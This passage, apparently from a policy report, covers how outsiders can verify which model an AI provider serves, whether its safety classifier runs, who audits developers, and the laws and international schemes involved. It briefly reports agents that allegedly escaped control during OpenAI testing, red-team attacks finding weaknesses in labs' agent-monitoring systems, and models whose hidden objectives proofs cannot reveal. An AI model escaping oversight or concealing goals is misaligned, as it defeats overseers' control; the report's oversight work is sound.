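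TOPLOC has been in practical use since 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used it to check work from computers the organisers didn't control. Verification was up to 100 times faster than generation. The project rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work. Checking a random sample was enough to give participants a reason to be honest, because they couldn't predict which work would be checked.

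### How DiFR uses a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues ask which model wrote the text. A model's random choices come from a formula that starts with a number called a seed. If the server and verifier use the same seed, they should choose almost the same tokens.

For each possible token i, many services calculate:

score = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's logit for token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is random noise generated from the seed. The service picks the token with the highest score. The verifier recalculates the scores and measures the gap between its highest score and its score for the token the service picked.

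Suppose the verifier scores "blue" at 7.31 and "red" at 7.30. If the server chose "red", the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain, but if it chose "green", which the verifier scores at 4.10, the gap is 3.21. One large gap might be a fluke, so the verifier caps extreme values and averages the gaps over many tokens. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues set the tolerance by running the correct model on several kinds of hardware and recording how large the gaps became. They then tested whether faulty services had larger gaps. They measured how well the method separated faulty batches from honest ones at false-alarm rates of up to 1%, with a score of 1 meaning perfect separation. The method scored above 0.999 on 4-bit models with 300 output tokens, but needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit compression of the model's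 working memory.

Choosing which runs count as honest is partly a judgement about what customers should accept. One widely used software package produced gaps about as large as those from 8-bit compression, even though it ran the right model at the right precision. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. Even without it, the simple average of the gaps failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on one of the models, though other ways of combining the gaps worked better.

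The token method stores nothing extra except the seed. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the model's activations into a short fingerprint and needs about two tokens to detect a 4-bit model. When the server and verifier used the same chips, it detected 8-bit memory compression very reliably with less than half a byte per token. With different chips, it needed 7.25 bytes for a score of 0.999, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. But Activation-DiFR shares TOPLOC's weakness, because it checks how the model processed the text but not how the server chose it.

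### The cost for a million requests a day

Suppose B serves a 32-billion-parameter model and receives a million requests a day, each with a 500-token question and a 500-token answer. Assume a graphics chip costs $2 an hour and serving the model costs 50 cents per million tokens, or $500 a day. At the speeds reported for Sable and FlashProve, proving one request takes about 20 seconds.

| Method | Chip time per day | Cost per day |
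|---|---|---|
| Prove every request at zkLLM's speed | 268,000 hours | $540,000 |
| Prove every request at the 2026 speed | 5,600 hours | $11,000 |
| Prove a random 0.1% at the 2026 speed | 5.6 hours | $11 |
| Rerun a random 0.1% | 15 minutes or less | 50 cents or less |

These costs cover only computation, and the proof estimates may be optimistic. Proving everything would cost 22 times as much as serving the model, but the systems in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that reported a slowdown were 24 to about 1,000 times slower. If both the model and the requests were ten times as large, all costs would rise at least a hundredfold. Proving everything would then cost more than $1 million a day, while proving the sample would cost only about $1,100.

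Repeated computation requires modest storage. TOPLOC's fingerprints would take up about 4 GB a day. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for proving only a sample, requires the server to keep about 1 KB for every generated token, or 500 GB a day for B.

If each check reliably detects a substitution, checking 1,000 random requests gives a 95% chance of finding one that affects 0.3% of traffic, according to the sampling formula for audits. DiFR needs several answers to detect a subtle fault, so it would be less likely to detect one that affected only occasional answers. If B treated one customer differently on a single request, the chance of sampling that request would be only 0.1%.

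At this sampling rate, the difference between $11 and 50 cents hardly matters because the verifier's staff and equipment would cost far more than either. B's choice should therefore depend mainly on who can hold its weights.

### Covering the classifier

Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so checking the weights covers them. A's classifier is a separate model, so it needs its own commitment. For each answer it releases, B could prove that the classifier with the published hash gave that answer a score below a committed threshold. A zero-knowledge proof can hide both the score and the threshold.

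B can prove this without proving how its main model generated the answer. If A's classifier has a billion parameters, proving its score for every request would cost about $350 a day at the same speed, instead of $11,000. A probe would be harder to cover because B would have to prove the main model's computation up to the layer whose activations the probe uses.

Sampling is a poor way to check that the classifier is running. Suppose B has switched off a classifier that would have blocked one answer in 10,000. The other 9,999 would still get passing scores if someone ran the classifier on them later. A random sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including one that should have been blocked, so a verifier who checked that many every day would need about a month for a 95% chance of finding one. Requiring a proof for every released answer would expose the problem much sooner,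 because B couldn't produce a valid proof for an answer that scored above the threshold.

The verifier could also rerun the classifier on every answer for about $16 a day, but it would need the text of every conversation, which B may have no right to share. The verifier would also have to ignore very small differences near the threshold, since an answer that scored 0.4999 on B's server might score 0.5001 elsewhere.

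Neither check shows by itself that an exempt account deserved its exemption. B could commit to a list of exempt accounts and prove that an unfiltered answer went to one of them, but someone would still have to examine the list.

### Who may hold the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, only B needs access to B's weights. South and colleagues note that their system still reveals the general type of model, such as whether it is a transformer.

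TOPLOC and DiFR require the verifier to have the model's weights. An open model's weights are public, so anyone can use these methods to check a company that serves one. DiFR also requires the company to let customers set the random seed and to disclose how it uses the seed to choose tokens. Customers can avoid this requirement by turning off random sampling, but a dishonest company could serve the correct model only to customers who do so.

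For a closed model, the verifier could be B itself, an auditor working on B's premises, or a government body that B trusts with its weights. B's own staff could use DiFR to catch mistakes, like the fault that made Claude insert Thai characters into English answers in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, simulated a similar fault by choosing 1% of tokens without regard to the probabilities the model assigned them. DiFR detected the fault on a Llama model using fairly few tokens. But the check would reassure the hospital group only if someone independent ran it.

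### Unsafe models and missing requests

B can commit to a dangerous model as easily as to a safe one. A proof would show that the model achieved its benchmark score, but B might have chosen an easy benchmark or trained the model on the questions. Publishing the commitment before anyone chooses the questions would prevent B from training the committed model on them. If the model has a hidden objective, the proofs will correctly confirm that the same model is still running but won't reveal the objective.

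The model in the proof may also differ from the one B tested, because proof systems often need a version with simpler arithmetic. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests proofs of randomly chosen layers on models of up to 70 billion parameters. It reports that one way of converting a model made it behave differently from the original, and warns that "a commitment does not establish quality". B would have to repeat its safety tests on the converted version and serve that version to customers.

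Both methods can miss requests that B leaves out of its log, because the verifier samples from that log. IMMACULATE reduces this problem by having the server send a commitment with every answer. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, receives an answer, and only then asks for a proof. B can't tell in advance which requests the auditor will challenge, and it can't change the record afterwards. But B could run a separate service without the classifier for a few customers. The auditor's requests would never reach that service, so the auditor would still need B's billing and chip records to look for it.

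## Who does the checking, who pays and what the law requires

An auditor needs permission to see developer B's billing and chip records, and at present B is usually the one who gives it. The choice of verifier therefore matters, because some people with the skill to check B's classifier have no right to see the records, while others can read every record but aren't allowed to tell the public what they found.

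### Six possible verifiers

The table compares the main candidates as things stood in late 2026.

| Verifier | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Potentially everything | Knows the company's systems well | Low, because the company employs the team | None without the company's consent |
| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on records and controls, often weaker on models | Weakened by the fee and any other business | Depends on the contract |
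| Non-profit evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | Strong on models' behaviour, but few staff | Takes no fee in METR's case, but needs continued access | Ranges from none without approval to nearly full |
| Government institute | Mostly by voluntary agreement | Strong on cyberattacks and weapons | Independent of the company, but not of politics | Can publish, but may keep findings secret |
| Rival developer | By agreement | Very high | Competes with the company it is judging | By agreement |
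| Employee who reports a problem | Whatever the job requires | Knows what happens in practice | Relies on the company for a salary | Little, outside the disclosures that the law protects |

Internal auditors work for the company but do not build or sell its products. They usually report to the board, so the managers they check can't overrule them. At B, they could search the logs for unscored answers every day, which would be expensive for an outsider. But they may not look until something embarrassing happens. Anthropic, for example, searched its old test runs for intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They also can't reassure the hospital group directly, because B decides which of their findings leave the company.

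In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) contrasts technical evaluators, who understand models and how people attack them, with assurance professionals, who are used to examining internal controls and evidence. She thinks AI assessments need both. B's claim depends more on assurance skills than most safety claims do, since it concerns settings, logs and lists of exempt accounts. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in there being more of them.

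Non-profit evaluators often work in a hurry. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio ended up with four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power, which he said lets them almost dictate terms.

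Those terms can cover what an evaluator may say. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, OpenAI set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its public summary. METR still made 17 recommendations. Even if a company never uses its right of approval, readers can't tell what the evaluator would have published without it. OpenAI describes its outside capability tests differently, as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods.

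Government institutes can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that few private evaluators have. Institutes in the United States and Britain have examined OpenAI's products under voluntary agreements, so a company that disliked the results could presumably leave. Governments can also be secretive. A June 2026 executive order provided for a voluntary federal process for reviewing advanced models, but the framework was still unpublished in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. Without the framework, the hospital group couldn't read the review's criteria and could hardly rely on its results.

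Rival developers probably have the most relevant skills, and OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 that rivals can publish criticism of each other's models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports Elon Musk's September 2026 proposal that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. A rival has a reason to be harsh, since bad results may win it customers, and a reason to be lenient, since its own model will be tested next. A rival would also be an awkward choice for checking B's classifier, because the checker needs access to B's customer records and thresholds.

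Employees may know things that other checkers would not think to ask about, such as a night team's habit of switching a classifier to record-only mode. They need a safe way to report such things. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy as of July 2025. California law has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

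### What happens when the audited company pays

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant ordinarily chose and paid its own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

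The researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their emissions. The researchers tested the changes together, so a regulator can't tell from the results whether paying auditors from a pool would have been enough without the repeat measurements.

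An AI auditor would face the same temptation if B paid its fee and could hire someone else next year. A second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again and get the right answer, and someone could similarly recheck a sample of B's classifier scores. But nobody could use a repeat measurement to check a finding that B's model has no hidden objective, so random checks would discipline AI auditors less on the claims where they have the most room for judgement.

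An evaluator can also have financial ties to a developer through other business. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which already helped sell Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2025) announced an earlier deal that included a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture would lose business if customers lost confidence in Claude, which creates a possible conflict of interest even if its evaluators are honest. NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation work addressed this possibility.

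METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that free access to their models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The investigators spent the credits on a model from the same family as the attacking models, so it may have shared their blind spots.

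METR has nevertheless published unfavourable findings, for example in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. This is good evidence that METR can resist pressure, but we can infer little from one evaluator's record about how a large market of competing auditors would behave.

### Accreditation, oversight, cooling-off periods and pooled funding

Accreditation means that a recognised body confirms that an auditor is competent and independent before anyone relies on its reports. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. These requirements would stop B from hiring a friendly consultant with no relevant skills, but a qualified auditor could still be too lenient.

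The United States tightened its rules for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In one year, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Members of an audit team must normally wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the company they audited, so that they have less reason to please a future employer. A similar waiting period for AI might need to cover moves in both directions between evaluators and developers, because both recruit from the same small group of researchers.

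AI has no overseer of this kind. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body in September 2026. The talks grew out of an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested a model similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers' fees fund that body, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. If no similar agency supervised an AI standards body, the industry would be inspecting itself.

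Pooled funding would let B pay for audits without choosing its auditor. Suppose each developer paid 0.01% of its revenue into a fund and an independent body assigned the auditors. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would contribute $2 million a year, which should pay for an audit at the second assurance level, based on the earlier estimate. Getting access is harder than raising the money, because a fund can't make B open its logs. Pooling therefore works best with a legal right to inspect.

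Auditors with such a right would also have to protect the information they saw. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A company that must give several auditors access has reason to ask how each one protects its files.

### The September pledges to embed evaluators

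On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also expand outside evaluators' access. If the companies keep these promises in full, an evaluator could ask the engineer who runs B's classifier how it works without negotiating each question first.

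Early in the negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, Reuters reported in October. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

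The table gives the position at the end of November.

| Developer and evaluator | Signed or staffed | Published or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR employees had access | METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | At work on one chapter of the same report | SecureBio had published a pilot review of the previous report |
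| Anthropic and Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Early stage | Anthropic planned model tests and attacks on safeguards |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Signed; Apollo was assembling a team of six | Two reports promised |
| OpenAI and METR | Signed for one training run; a second assessment awaited agreement on its scope | METR had published an earlier test of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Signed; about eight more weeks planned for early 2027 | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
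| OpenAI and Goodfire | Signed | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some for the public |

Anthropic had moved faster and further. But the two October and November reviews resemble work METR had done before it had staff inside the company, so we can't tell from them how much the embedding added. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture also looks less complete than it did at first. NPR reported in September that Accenture's evaluators would have employee-like access, but in October Anthropic told Reuters that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

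OpenAI's terms for Apollo, as thezvi quotes them, usefully bar OpenAI from requesting removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how each removal affects readers' ability to judge the result. Mother Jones reports, however, that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the research teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

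In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI also presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which call for much less than employee-like access. The agreements may well fulfill those commitments, but they do not meet Altman's standard of employee-like access.

The METR test published in October comes closer to what the hospital group needs, because it examined a safeguard in use. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In March, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and also found weaknesses. Attack exercises don't establish how often the monitoring runs, however.

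### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting, presents both sides.

Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR investigation, wrote that the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had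 leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the technical staff to remove her access.

OpenAI denied this. It told NPR that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said an internal investigation had found a serious breach that the researchers' public letter did not mention. OpenAI also said that it never dismisses people for raising concerns and that it agreed with the letter's call to keep advanced models open to monitoring. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying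 the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI has not described the breach, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI may just be following the usual practice of keeping personnel matters private. The three researchers know what they were told but may not know everything the investigation found.

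Either account is a problem for auditors. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping evaluators. If OpenAI is right, three experienced employees misjudged or ignored the limits on what they could share, and less experienced colleagues will probably say as little as possible. A written rule would help in both cases by listing what staff may tell a named evaluator and protecting anyone who stays within the list.

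California's protection for employees might not have covered these conversations. SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, protects staff responsible for managing critical risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. A non-profit evaluator is not on that list. None of the three people is reported to have made a claim under the law.

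### What each law requires

Legal duties are gradually replacing some of the voluntary ones. The table covers the instruments whose duties or incentives fall directly on developers.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | Who checks | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
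| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | The state attorney general enforces | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general enforces | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
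| California SB 813 | Nothing, because taking part is voluntary | Private organisations that the state certifies | January 2027, with certification due by January 2028 | None for staying out |
| White House accord | Monitor models, maintain internal controls and engage an outside auditor or evaluator | An auditor or evaluator that the developer chooses | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

The EU has the strongest power to inspect AI models. The Commission can demand documents, request access to source code, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. But it does not have to inspect every developer regularly, and according to NPR, the AI Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them.

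Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls SB 53 the first American law regulating developers of the most advanced models. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The firm also reports that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", without whom his office would struggle to question a developer's account.

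California added two laws about those who check AI systems in September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) dates the law of that name to 9 September. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the law sets up independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Both laws address who is qualified to audit B, but neither requires B to hire anyone.

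Illinois goes further with SB 315, which provides for outside audits of developers starting in 2028. NPR was therefore right to report in autumn 2026 that no law then in force required outside evaluations. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would require the leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it.

Six companies signed the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Desai points out that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what counts as independence. One signatory could invite METR to spend a year inside the company while another paid a consultant to read its policies for a week, and both could claim to have kept the promise.

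### Publishing a policy and proving that the company follows it

Laws like SB 53 do not require audits. Suppose B's published framework promises that A's classifier scores every answer. SB 53 requires B to publish the framework, comply with it and make no materially false statements about its compliance, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. B does not have to regularly prove to an outsider that the classifier is on, so the attorney general would have to learn of a gap from an incident, a complaint or an employee.

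This affects how well the penalties deter. Switching off the classifier in the earlier example would save B $350,000 a year. A $1 million fine would outweigh that saving only if the chance of being caught and fined was above 35%, and without routine inspection it could easily be lower. Under the EU's rules, B could be fined up to $600 million on revenue of $20 billion, so even a 0.06% chance would be enough. The larger the penalty, the less frequent the checks need to be. This calculation leaves out B's reputation, which might matter more to it than the smaller fine.

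Older laws can also apply to false claims about safety. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI had reported these to his office as cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, so not all of them are confirmed cyberattacks.

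OpenAI replied that it had worked openly to understand and fix the problem, and that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court might count violations differently. The other remedies could matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records, but only long after the safeguard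 has failed.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Under the accord, an auditor could report that B's classifier had been off for a month, but B and its board would still decide what to do next.

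### Checks between rival states

An attorney general cannot enforce an international AI agreement by fining a foreign government. If the United States and China agreed, for example, not to widely deploy very powerful models before testing them for certain dangers, each would need hard-to-fake evidence that the other was complying. Each would also want to keep its models and military uses of AI secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, considers how states could check compliance with such rules for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. It proposes six layers of verification, designed so that the same problem is unlikely to defeat them all.

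1. Security features in the chips. A chip could sign a record of the work it did, much as an enclave attests to the software it has loaded. The other state would have to trust the chip's design and manufacture.
2. Network taps. Inspectors attach separate devices to the cables that link the chips, and the devices record fingerprints of the data passing through. A secure facility that both sides trust could later repeat a random sample of the computation and compare the results.
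3. Analogue sensors. Instruments measure physical signs such as power use. They reveal less about the work than a network tap does, but they could expose chips that run hard while their owner reports them idle.
4. Whistleblower programmes. Engineers who know of a violation get a safe way to report it and protection afterwards.
5. Interviews. Inspectors question staff at data centres and AI companies and look for contradictions between their answers and the records.
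6. Intelligence gathering. Each state uses its own satellites, intercepted communications and human sources, as it does for other weapons agreements.

The first three layers monitor known chips, so they can't detect a data centre that a state never declared. The other three can, because a secret project needs builders, engineers and a lot of electricity. People are harder to protect across borders, and an engineer who reports a violation by an authoritarian government may risk much more than a job. A state can also coach the staff it sends to interviews.

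Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of detecting a particular violation. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. If the first three share a weakness and so succeed or fail together, they count as one layer, and the chance falls to about 94%. The main attraction of combining methods is that the chance is still high in that case. For an undeclared site, only the last three layers would apply, and the chance would be about 88%.

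More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer had a 2% chance of wrongly indicating a violation in a given year, at least one would do so in about 11% of years. The two states would need a procedure for resolving alarms, such as a further inspection within days, so that a faulty sensor did not end the agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could eventually verify compliance in this way, but the hardware layers still need substantial research. Until that is done, states would have to rely on interviews, informants, spies and access to whatever computing centres the other side agreed to open.
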